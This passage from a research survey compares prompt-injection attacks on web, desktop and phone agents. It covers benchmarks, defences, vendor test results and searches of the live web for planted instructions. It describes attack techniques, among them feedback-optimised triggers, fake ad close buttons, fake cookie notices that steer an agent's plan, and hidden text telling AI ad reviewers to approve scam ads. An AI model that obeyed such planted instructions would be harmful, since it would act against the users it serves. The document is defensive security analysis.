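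The gap between starting and finishing also matters for AdInject, whose attacker expects the steps after the click to be easier. A commenter has to guide the agent through a real site's menus, while an advertiser can make the next page as simple as they like. But an advertiser who wants the agent to act on another site, such as the user's email, faces the same difficulty as the commenter.

### When the agent has to find the text itself

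Most RedTeamCUA tests begin on the page that contains the attacker's text because GPT-4o often failed to reach that page in preliminary tests. Liao and colleagues also ran 50 tests from the start of the user's task. They chose those in which attacks had succeeded most often across agents, so the attack success rates are not averages for the whole benchmark. A later version of the paper adds newer models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

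| Model | Did not reach the right page | Ignored the text | Tried but failed | Recognised the attack | Completed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 24 of 50 (48%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 38 of 46 (83%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 of 50 (50%) |

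The attack succeeded equally often against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, but for different reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to reach the right page in 15 runs, and the attack succeeded in 71% of the other 35. Claude Opus 4.6 always reached the page but recognised the attack half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, released between the two, was good enough at using a computer to complete the attacker's task but seldom noticed the attack.

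An agent can therefore look safer than it is because it fails to find the attacker's page. On the same 50 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attack success rate was 100% when it started on that page. Operator's rate fell from 46% to 10% when it had to find the page, but most of its remaining protection came from human oversight. Operator raised a safety warning in 30 of the 50 runs, and the researchers assumed the user would heed it. Its rate was 42% with a user who approved everything.

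Later Claude models have probably improved further. In the ANGLER tests, attack text in ordinary page content rarely worked against Claude Sonnet 5.5, although those tests covered different sites and goals.

### What remains on a phone

On Android, outsiders without special privileges mostly can't inject hidden HTML, because sandboxing normally stops one app from changing what another displays. *Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers what such an outsider could still do.

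| Method | Why it is or isn't useful to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Window drawn over another app | Needs a permission that Android doesn't grant by default |
| Notification | Needs no special permission, but disappears quickly and has little room for text |
| Copy of another app's name or icon | Can only influence which app the agent opens |
| Text in an email, message, post or product listing | Stays on the screen and has room for detailed instructions |
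| Fake dialog inside the attacker's own app | Stays on the screen, but the user must install the app |

Only the email and the fake dialog met the researchers' requirements for privilege, reliability and space. Anyone can send an email, but the fake dialog requires the user to install a tampered copy of an app, such as an unofficial ad-free version. Inside that app, the attacker has powers similar to a website owner's.

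The sandbox leaves some other routes open. *Systematic Categorization, Construction and Evaluation of New Attacks* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attacker could hide a trigger in an app's icon or in a wallpaper that the user downloads. It also lists web pages as a route, since a phone's browser displays them just as a computer's does. Sandboxing therefore protects native apps from outside changes, but websites opened on a phone still pose the threats described earlier.

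### What MobileProbe's rates measure

Jin and colleagues built MobileProbe to find effective triggers for these two methods. The system first observes the agent completing a task without an attack, then chooses a page on the agent's route where an outsider could plausibly write. It generates several texts, tests the most promising ones on the agent, and rewrites them based on the results, with up to 15 runs per task. An attacker could post the finished text from an ordinary account, but producing it requires query access to the agent and knowledge of the user's task.

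The table shows how often attacks through text in ordinary content succeeded, with each method tested on the same pages. It covers 44 tasks in five apps for email, messaging, social media, workplace chat and shopping. The combined agent uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to plan and a smaller model to locate elements on the screen.

| How the attacker wrote the text | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Combined agent | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B |
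|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from an existing benchmark | 10.6% | 10.6% | 40.9% |
| One attempt by a language model | 7.6% | 12.9% | 15.2% |
| MobileProbe, with feedback from the agent | 81.8% | 78.0% | 78.8% |

Most of the improvement came from feedback. Even the single attempt used the victim's task and a screenshot of the page, which a stranger sending an email wouldn't have. An ordinary user who can't test the text on the agent would therefore probably get results closer to the first two rows, or worse. One who can install the agent and guess the task could get closer to the last row.

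The scoring may exaggerate the attack success rates. Scripts check the outcomes, but a language model also judges cases where an agent follows the attacker's instructions but lacks the skill to finish, so some attacks counted as successes may be incomplete. For attacks that aim to disrupt the user's task, the script checks whether that task failed. Gemini failed about 45% of the tasks without any attack, so some of the failures counted as successful attacks might have happened anyway.

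The researchers used root access to a simulated phone to draw the text over the app's screen, with software that matched its position and appearance to the original content. This method protects real users, but like AdInject's mock server, it bypassed any spam filter or moderator that would have checked a real email or post.

MobileProbe measures how often agents encounter the attacker's content, which most studies assume. Agents missed the content in 12–23% of tasks, depending on the agent, when a human expert chose its location in advance, and in 4–6% when MobileProbe chose a location from the agent's own earlier route. These figures cover both text and fake dialogs, and include only tasks that had already led the agent through a suitable page or app.

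Before that selection, the researchers had 117 tasks, of which 44 (about 38%) took the agent to a page where an outsider could plausibly have written something. Benchmark tasks aren't a sample of what people ask their phones to do, and a page that accepts outside text usually contains no attack. Still, the figure suggests that ordinary tasks such as opening an email or comparing products often expose an agent to a stranger's words, even if it never visits a suspicious site.

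## When is a strong attacker the right assumption?

A stranger who sends an email has far less power than someone who holds the weights of the agent's model, so studies that give the attacker the weights tend to overstate the danger that most agents face today. They can still be the right way to test a defence, because that requires a different attacker than estimating how often attacks will succeed.

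### The case for assuming more

The main argument for assuming a strong attacker is that a defence which stops one should also stop weaker ones. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to justify assuming an attacker who knows the user's task and can roughly predict the agent's plan. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), a paper on image classifiers, applies it to model access. An attacker who can compute gradients can also ignore them, so a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.

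Access to the weights is also realistic for some products. Han and colleagues gave the WebMirage attacker the agent's code and weights partly to represent agents built from open-source parts. Private weights can also leak, and a company can't undo a leak once the files have been copied.

Security engineers also try not to rely on the attacker's ignorance. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In the threat model of *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), the attacker likewise knows the system's whole design, including its defences, but can't alter the model's weights or the software that enforces the rules. *RedVisor* (2026), which proposes a defence against injected instructions, assumes the attacker has every parameter, including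 those of the defence.

Private weights would be a poor secret key for a company to rely on, because replacing a model costs far more than changing a password.

Earlier work on images gives another reason for caution. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) got past seven of nine published defences by adapting its attacks to them.

### The case for assuming less

Critics reply that strong assumptions can lead researchers to study the wrong problem. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that most papers on defending image classifiers studied abstract games with no connection to a specific security concern. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which draws on evaluations of deployed systems, adds that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

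Researchers in network intrusion detection have had the same argument. Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a real attacker who computed gradients, so their view, as *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) summarises it, is that "Real attackers don't compute gradients". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concludes that most defences against gradient attacks in this field have serious drawbacks and achieve little.

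One reply comes from malware detection research. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients would search in much the same way, but by trying random changes and keeping the best. This reply works for attackers who can run the target many times, but not for the AdInject advertiser, who can't run it at all.

The comparison with network intrusion also has limits. Outsiders usually can't query an intrusion detector, and they can't change one feature of network traffic without affecting others. But anyone can install an open-source web agent, and a seller can alter any pixel in a photo. Few people would notice an altered photo, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence that such attacks are rare.

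The argument about wasted effort is harder to dismiss. A developer could have spent early 2025 filtering faint patterns out of images and still had a GPT-4o agent that clicked AdInject's fake close button in 94% of tasks.

### Estimating risk and testing a defence

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* that assuming an attacker who can change anything in the agent's environment is "helpful for validating defenses" but overstates what real attackers can do. These claims can both be true because a defence test and a risk estimate measure different things.

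A risk estimate has to include how common each kind of attacker is. For one visit by an agent to a site, a rough version is

$$R = \sum_k q_k \, e_k \, s_k$$

where $q_k$ is the chance that an attacker of type $k$ has placed a trigger on the site, $e_k$ is the chance that the agent encounters it, and $s_k$ is the success rate after that. A white-box study measures $s_k$ for one type of attacker. If $q_k$ is one in a million, a success rate of 92% adds almost nothing to the risk.

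A test of a defence $D$ looks for the attack that works best against it:

$$V(D) = \max_{a \in A} \mathrm{ASR}(a, D)$$

Here $A$ is the set of attacks available to the attacker, regardless of how many people would use them. A weaker attacker chooses from a subset of $A$, so their best result can't be higher than $V(D)$. A low $V(D)$ therefore means that every weaker attacker also does poorly. A high $V(D)$ shows that the defence can fail, but not that it will fail often.

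Researchers can measure only the attacks they try, so the highest success rate they measure may be lower than $V(D)$. In the AgentDojo tests described earlier, the query-only method beat the gradient method, so a developer who tested only the gradient method would have underestimated even the black-box attacker.

Testing against a strong attacker covers a weaker one only if the strong attacker can do everything the weaker one can. The WebMirage attacker has the model's weights but can't add text to the page, while the AdInject attacker lacks the weights but can write an advertisement. Neither can do everything the other can, so a defence that stops one may not stop the other. To cover both, a test needs an attacker who has the weights and can write an advertisement.

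### Defences against a different attack

Han and colleagues show what happens when a defence meets an attack it wasn't designed for. They tested WebMirage, which alters one image so that the agent clicks the attacker's item, against three existing defences for agents:

- WebSentinel looks for injected instructions in the page's text.
- Consistency Check captions the page's images separately and compares the captions with the agent's own interpretation.
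- WebGuard judges how risky an action is before the agent carries it out.

They also tried altering every product image on the page before the agent saw it. In the table, accuracy is the agent's success rate without an attack. It starts at 100% because the researchers kept only tasks that the undefended agent had completed.

| Defence | ASR | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 100.0% |
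| WebSentinel | 86.5% | 98.6% |
| Consistency Check | 90.5% | 92.5% |
| WebGuard | 91.9% | 100.0% |
| JPEG compression | 75.2% | 89.3% |
| Slight blur | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| Random noise, up to 8/255 | 81.4% | 90.2% |
| Random noise, up to 16/255 | 45.7% | 58.5% |

The three agent defences left WebMirage's attack success rate at 86.5–91.9%. This isn't surprising, since the attack adds no instructions, doesn't need a false caption, and leads to an ordinary click on a product. A developer who relied on these defences would have little protection against WebMirage, though the results don't show that the defences fail at what they were designed to do.

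Among the image treatments, JPEG compression is the most relevant to estimating risk, because many websites already compress uploaded photos. A seller on such a site might succeed less often than the headline rate of 91.9%, but still often enough to profit. Only the strongest noise halved the attack's success rate, and it also made the agent fail about four in ten of the tasks it could otherwise complete.

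Han and colleagues then designed a defence specifically against WebMirage. Because the attack depends on the item's label, the agent's software replaced simple labels such as "A" with random six-character codes and changed them at every step. The attack success rate, averaged over five models on 630 shopping tasks, fell from 93.8% to 11.7%, but accuracy without an attack also fell, from 100% to 15.9%.

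Accuracy fell by 84% and the attack success rate by 88%, so the agent's ability to do the user's task declined almost as much as its tendency to do the attacker's. Much of the apparent protection may come from small models struggling with the random labels. Phi-3 Vision had the highest accuracy with them, 29.4%, but also the highest attack success rate, 17.7%. Han and colleagues suggest that training could teach models to use the labels, but they don't know whether the protection would last after that training.

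### Warnings about advertisements

The AdInject attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights, yet simple warnings did little to stop the attack. Wang and colleagues tested three warnings on a GPT-4o agent that read the accessibility tree and a screenshot. They tried each warning in the system prompt and beside the user's goal. The table shows the share of VisualWebArena tasks in which the agent clicked the advertisement.

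| Warning | In the system prompt | Beside the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.51% | 93.51% |
| Beware of distracting content | 93.99% | 93.51% |
| Don't interact with advertisements | 92.60% | 92.60% |
| Don't interact with advertisements, and don't click the "Close AD" button | 89.35% | 56.94% |

The general warnings left the rate above 92%. The agent may not have classified the notice as an advertisement, or it may not have counted closing an advertisement as interacting with it. The most specific warning helped much more when it was placed beside the user's goal than in the system prompt, perhaps because the model gave more weight to text next to the task.

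The agent still completed many of its tasks with every warning tested beside the goal. With the most specific warning, it completed 46.29%, compared with 45.83% without a warning. But to write that warning, the developer must already know the wording on the attacker's button. An advertiser who can change the wording doesn't face the same defence, so even 56.94% is an optimistic estimate. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may follow general warnings better.

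### Detectors for owners and users

In WAInjectBench, Liu and colleagues tested 12 injection detectors, including two that combined other detectors and raised an alarm if any of them did. They divided attackers into website owners, who can change anything on the page, and malicious users, who can only post content. An intruder who takes over a site counts as an owner.

The table shows the share of malicious samples that the detectors flagged. In the "any" columns, a sample counts if at least one individual detector flagged it. The image columns cover screenshots, and the last row gives the false alarm rate on harmless samples.

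| Attack | Attacker | Any text detector | Any image detector | GPT-4o on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASP | User | 60.7% | 100% | 92.9% |
| VWA-Adv, captions with instructions | User | 40.4% | 12.0% for all VWA-Adv screenshots | 0% for all VWA-Adv screenshots |
| VWA-Adv, captions without instructions | User | 8.3% | Included above | Included above |
| EIA, with instructions | Owner | 100% | 84.1% | 77.6% |
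| EIA, without instructions | Owner | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pop-ups | Owner | 1.4% | 84.7% | 75.5% |
| WebInject | Owner | Not tested | 12.8% | 0% |
| Harmless samples | None | 1.7% | 16.8% | 0.3% |

The detectors found most attacks that contained clear instructions or visibly changed the page, whether an owner or a user had placed them, so an owner's attack was not always harder to detect. They missed most attacks that did neither. Pop-ups were an exception for the text detectors, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to extra text that hid the instructions.

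The image detectors raised at least one alarm on 16.8% of clean screenshots but only 12.8% of those altered by WebInject, so the 12.8% is not evidence that they can recognise the attack. They also flagged screenshots altered by VWA-Adv less often than clean ones. For visible attacks, GPT-4o was much better than all the image detectors together because it rarely raised a false alarm, but it detected none of the WebInject screenshots.

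The attacker's category isn't always clear either. Liu and colleagues classify the attacker in VPI-Bench as a user in their table but as an owner in their text. Neither label covers the whole benchmark, since its triggers include both emails and pop-ups.

A text detector trained on WASP found 90% of new WASP samples but none from any other attack. A developer who tested it only on comments from ordinary users would not have known that it missed the other attacks.

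Testing against a strong attacker can show what a detector misses, but judging whether users would tolerate the detector also requires a realistic estimate of how common attacks are. Liu and colleagues estimate that running all the text detectors on a page of comments would raise a false alarm on about 15.5% of clean pages, because a typical page contains nearly seven pieces of text and any one of them can trigger an alarm. If 10 pages in 10,000 contained an attack like those in WASP, the detectors would find about 6 of them and raise about 1,550 false alarms.

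### Separating the plan from the page

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL, a system for agents that call software functions, to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their version keeps all page content away from the model that chooses the agent's actions, instead of trying to recognise hostile content.

A planner model receives the user's request and a list of available tools, then writes a complete program for the task before the agent looks at the screen. A separate perception model reads the screen when the program calls it and returns a value, such as a button's position or a yes-or-no answer. Ordinary software runs the program and uses these values to choose between steps the planner has already written.

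For the kettle request, the program might check for a cookie notice, close it if there is one, find the search box, type "blue kettle" and open a listing under £40. The planner has to prepare for pages it can't see, so it writes many alternatives. Plans for these screen tasks contained an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo tasks.

If a listing told this agent to email the user's address book to a stranger, nothing would happen, because the program has no step that does so and an attacker can't add one, even with full control of the page. Foerster and colleagues call this property control flow integrity. It doesn't protect the values that the perception model returns. The table shows the powers that other attacks rely on.

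| Attacker's power | What separation prevents | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the whole HTML | Adding actions to the plan | Put a false button or field where the plan expects a real one |
| One image or advertisement | Adding actions to the plan | Mislead the perception model about what to click |
| Knowledge of the user's request | Using it to give the planner new instructions | Predict what the plan will look for |
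| The planner's weights | Attacking the planner through the page | Predict its plans |
| The perception model's weights | Adding actions to the plan | Optimise an image to produce a wrong value |

Foerster and colleagues call the remaining attacks branch steering, because a wrong value can send the program down a branch the planner intended for a different situation. In one demonstration, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement sent the agent to the attacker's page. In another, the researchers used the weights of the perception model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, to alter a banner on a medicines website. The model then chose a link to a particular drug instead of the natural products database the user wanted, and gave a plausible reason. Checking the model's answers against the page's structure and with a second model did not reliably stop the attacks.

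WebMirage would probably work despite the separation too. The planner has no advance list of the kettles a shop will display, so the perception model has to choose one, and WebMirage corrupts that choice. EIA's false form fields could also work if the perception model mistook one for the real field. Nobody appears to have tested either attack on this system.

The researchers assumed that the attacker could roughly predict the plan, but the fake cookie notice requires much less knowledge. Although plans for the same task usually differed a lot, handling cookie notices is routine in browsing, and the planner's system prompt includes an instruction to prepare for them. An advertiser could therefore expect a plan to cover cookie notices without knowing the task. In this case, assuming a strong attacker helped the researchers find an attack that a weaker one could use.

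### What separation costs

The planner can't change its plan when a page differs from what the plan assumed, so the agent fails more tasks. Foerster and colleagues measured this on OSWorld with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). Without separation and with a 15-step limit, the agent completed 109 tasks that could be checked automatically. With separation, it completed 28.4% of those tasks using a single plan, and at least one of five plans succeeded on 56.9%.

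The 28.4% may slightly overstate the loss, because the tasks were selected from those the ordinary agent had completed once, and it might not have completed all of them again. The 56.9% is too high for everyday use, because it depends on someone knowing which of the five plans will work. Trying them one after another could place the same order twice.

The paper also reports that UI-TARS improved with separation, from 24.4% of all OSWorld tasks to 29.0%. The separated agent had three plans for that result, and both figures include 30 tasks that the benchmark automatically counts as successes. Without those tasks, UI-TARS completed 17.7% on its own and 15.0% with separation and one plan. UI-TARS, a small model, lost much less than Claude did, probably because a more capable planner made up for some of its weaknesses.

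Separation used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and 6.57 times as many with checks by a second model. Foerster and colleagues expect better planners to reduce the loss in task success. GPT-5, the best of the nine planners they compared, completed 12 of 17 tasks.

Better planning can't help when the page has to supply the steps. In RedTeamCUA, for example, users ask the agent to follow installation instructions that it finds online. The planner has to read those instructions before it can write the program, which exposes it to the attacker again.

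## What do product tests and attacks found on the live web show?

Most of the studies so far attacked research agents on copied or simulated sites. Developers of commercial agents can also test their own products with safeguards on to measure how often an attack works once the agent encounters it. Anyone can search public web pages for instructions planted for AI systems to see which attacks people actually try.

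### Anthropic's tests

The most detailed product figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 (*System Card*, 2026).

The browser test has 129 environments that Anthropic kept out of training. Professional red-teamers supplied the injections, with ten attempts per environment. Anthropic chose environments in which the agent always sees the attack, so exposure is again set to one, and a script checks whether the injection worked. The computer-use test has only 14 scenarios but allows 200 attempts in each. Its attacker is Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and human insight and doesn't require the target's weights.

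Anthropic calls the threat model "deliberately permissive". The attacker can tune the injections to the test scenarios and learn from the model's responses, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every attempt. The results aren't broken down by write access, so they don't show whether an attacker who can only post comments would succeed less often than one who owns the site.

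Anthropic tested two sets of safeguards. Probes inspect what the agent reads and flag suspected instructions. Auto mode adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. All the models used extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting).

| Model | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, auto mode | Computer use, no safeguards | Computer use, probes |
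|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% (9 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 1.46% (4 of 14) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% (71 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 0.46% (3 of 14) |

Auto mode stopped nearly all attacks in the browser, even for models that were easy to attack without it. Probes alone were much less effective in the computer-use test. This might mean that blocking actions works better than detecting injected instructions, but the two tests used different attackers and tasks, so they don't establish which works better.

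The attacks succeeded in none of the 129 scenarios, but if these were a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The injection tests don't measure how often auto mode blocks something the user wanted. They also leave out a common configuration. Anthropic ran the browser test in Claude Cowork, an agent product that always uses the probes, but compared auto mode only against a setup with no safeguards.

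A model's result on computer-use tasks poorly predicted its result on browser tasks. Mythos 5 resisted nearly all attempts in the computer-use test, but attacks succeeded against it in more than half of the browser scenarios.

Earlier results are hard to compare with these. In a test of its browser extension, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and counted only the attacks that the model encountered. The attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, was 8.0% without safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The newer Opus 4.8 had a much higher rate without safeguards, but it faced a different set of attacks, so the two figures don't show that Claude became easier to attack.

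### Attempts and scenarios

Suppose an attack has a probability $p$ of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If an agent resists 99% of independent attempts ($p$ = 1%), an attacker who can try 100 times ($k$ = 100) has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are rarely independent. At 31.5% per attempt, ten independent attempts would have broken about 98% of the browser scenarios for Opus 4.8, or 126 of the 129. The attacker actually broke 81, or 63%. The main reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If $p_i$ is the success rate in scenario $i$, the expected share of $n$ scenarios with at least one success is

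$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

which is never higher than the simple formula gives for the average of the $p_i$. Take an average of 1% and 100 attempts again. If every scenario has a rate of 1%, the attacker can expect to break 63% of them. If a tenth of the scenarios have a rate of 10% and the rest can't be broken, the figure is only 10%.

Opus 5's result in the computer-use test is close to this second case. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. If attempts had succeeded independently at that average rate, about nine of the 14 scenarios would have had at least one successful attack.

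The gap between the actual success rate and the rate expected from independent attempts tends to widen with more attempts, because attacks succeed on the easy cases first. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates against that model on a Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Independent attempts would have given about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, shows a similar pattern. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt on a GUI agent running this model succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. At the 17.8% rate, 200 independent attempts would have made success practically certain.

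Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt, as in the query-based searches described earlier. But a provider that notices the early attempts can block the later ones.

Which rate matters depends on the attack. An attacker who wants one company's data and can keep sending emails cares about the chance of at least one success. An attacker who puts a trigger on a public page cares how many visiting agents obey it. If 100,000 agents read a trigger that works 0.2% of the time (both numbers are invented), the attacker can expect 200 successes, whether or not the attempts are independent.

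That attacker would also use their best trigger rather than an average one. Without safeguards, at least one attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 of the 129 browser scenarios. In those 11, about 43% of attempts succeeded, compared with 3.70% across all 129.

### Comparing developers

Anthropic also reports results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several AI developers. Its 28 scenarios cover coding, computer use and other tools. Participants in a competition searched for injections that would cause irreversible harm, such as deleting data or sending money, and the testers kept 1,130 that worked across many models. Because these attacks are fixed in advance, the benchmark does not test models against an attacker who adapts to each one.

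| Model | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

The Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while the others ran through their public interfaces, which may include some, so any bias should favour Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic warns that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable, because participants had used it to find the attacks. The benchmark also mixes several kinds of task, so its ranking may not match how the models rank as browser agents. For example, Opus 4.8 did slightly better than Sonnet 5 on this benchmark but far worse in the browser.

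OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar method for ChatGPT Atlas, a browser whose agent mode reads pages, clicks and types for the user. The attacker is a model trained by reinforcement learning. According to company statements quoted by ITPro, it learns from its own successes and failures, and OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that currently work. This attacker can test attacks on the agent far more freely than an outsider could.

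An attacker can succeed with little write access, though. CIOL's *How ChatGPT Atlas Is Being Hardened Against Prompt Injection Attacks* describes an internal demonstration in which the user asked for help with an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email led the agent to send a resignation letter instead. One success doesn't show how often the attack would work, or whether it would still work after retraining.

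Neither OpenAI nor Google expects a complete fix for prompt injection. OpenAI has said it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, takes the same view of Gemini in Google's office software, where an attack may work even if the user hasn't typed anything. An assistant that reads email and documents faces some of the same attackers as a browser agent, but success rates for one wouldn't apply to the other.

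Outside researchers have found flaws in shipped products too. Brave disclosed one in Perplexity's Comet browser and later warned that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, as Fortune reported. Such a disclosure shows that an attack can get past a real product's defences, which a test on a research agent can't show. But it doesn't give a success rate, and it describes a single version of software that its maker can change at any time. Brave makes a competing browser, which is a reason to check its broader claim against independent tests, but not to dismiss the flaw it found in Comet.

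### Instructions on public web pages

Three groups published searches of the live web in spring 2026. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, and reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles. They added results from Censys and Shodan, which scan internet-connected servers.

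Google searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl for similar phrases, used Gemini to classify the matches and had people check the results. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, used the company's own monitoring data.

| Search | What it found | Did it test whether AI systems obey? |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages | Yes, 13 models summarising pages |
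| Google | No total; malicious cases rose 32% from November 2025 to February 2026 | No |
| Palo Alto Networks | No total; 12 cases described in detail | No |

Injections were rare in the academic study. In Common Crawl alone, 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages had one, or about one in 124,000. An agent's chance of encountering one could be higher or lower, because agents don't visit pages at random. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites, though some topics, including shopping and job listings, had higher rates even there. The search missed injections with unusual wording and didn't cover pages behind a login.

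About 80% of the instructions came from the site's operator, and about 20% from content that others had supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements. Comments and similar user contributions accounted for only 1.4%. (The published shares add up to slightly more than 100%.) Most of the people behind the instructions therefore had the strongest form of write access, but to their own site rather than a trusted site they had broken into.

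Few of them were trying to rob anyone. The table shows what the instructions were for, and some had more than one aim.

| Aim | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing content or personal information | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Replace the system's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
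| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Obtain secrets or a system prompt | 13 |

Google found a similar mixture of pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. One site tried to lure AI systems to a page that never finishes loading. The few attempts to steal data or delete files were crude, and Google thinks most came from site owners who were experimenting or joking. Google also reported a 32% rise in malicious cases, which is hard to interpret without a total because it could mean an increase from 25 pages to 33.

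Palo Alto Networks describes pages with more serious aims, including some that try to make an agent donate money, buy running shoes or send $5,000 to someone's account. The company concludes that attackers are actively weaponising the technique, whereas Google describes pranks and experiments. Both accounts can be right, because Palo Alto Networks judged severity by what the instruction's author wanted, and even a crude instruction can have a harmful aim.

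### Would a GUI agent see them, and would it obey?

Most of the instructions found in the academic study would never reach a GUI agent. About half were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display. Khodayari and colleagues also checked these least, treating every match in a header as genuine. Thousands more were in comments, metadata and structured data for search engines, which mainly reach agents that read raw HTML.

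Only 4,608 instructions were in HTML elements that a browser could display. When the researchers opened those pages in January 2026, 1,583 of the instructions were gone and 2,703 were hidden, for example because the text was the same colour as its background. The visible instructions numbered 236, about 1.5% of the original total.

Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs. The researchers checked by hand whether the model had followed the injected instruction.

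| Form of the page | Runs in which the model obeyed | Runs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text was the riskiest form, probably because it removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. The low rates for HTML and full responses are partly due to pages being too long for some models to process. Small models followed the injected instructions in 4.2% of runs, compared with 0.6% for closed commercial models. In six runs, a model identified the injection but still followed it.

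These runs show that injections from real pages can influence a model, but the models were only writing summaries, with no browser to control and no account to spend from. When they obeyed an injection, they often did something harmless, such as switching to German. None of the three searches confirmed that a deployed agent had carried out a harmful instruction from a page.

### Comparison with the laboratory attacks

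The closest match to an attack through advertising is a scam page that Palo Alto Networks found in December 2025. It advertised military glasses at a fake discount and contained 24 hidden injections, all telling an AI ad reviewer, not a shopping agent, to approve the advertisement. If such an attack worked, it would weaken ad review, which is one of the main obstacles to AdInject, but Palo Alto Networks knows of no confirmed success against a deployed reviewer. The attacker knew what kind of task the reviewer would have but apparently not which wording would work, which may be why the page repeats the message in so many forms.

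| Laboratory assumption | Evidence from the live web | Could these searches have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Control of a whole page | Common, mostly on the author's own site | Yes, if the text used familiar phrases |
| An ordinary post or listing | Present, including job advertisements | Only on pages open to crawlers |
| Knowledge of the user's exact request | No confirmed case | Not easily, since a crawler doesn't know the request |
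| A paid advertisement shown to the agent | No confirmed case | Rarely, because the archives hold mostly static pages |
| An image optimised with a model's weights | No confirmed case | No, because the searches looked for words |

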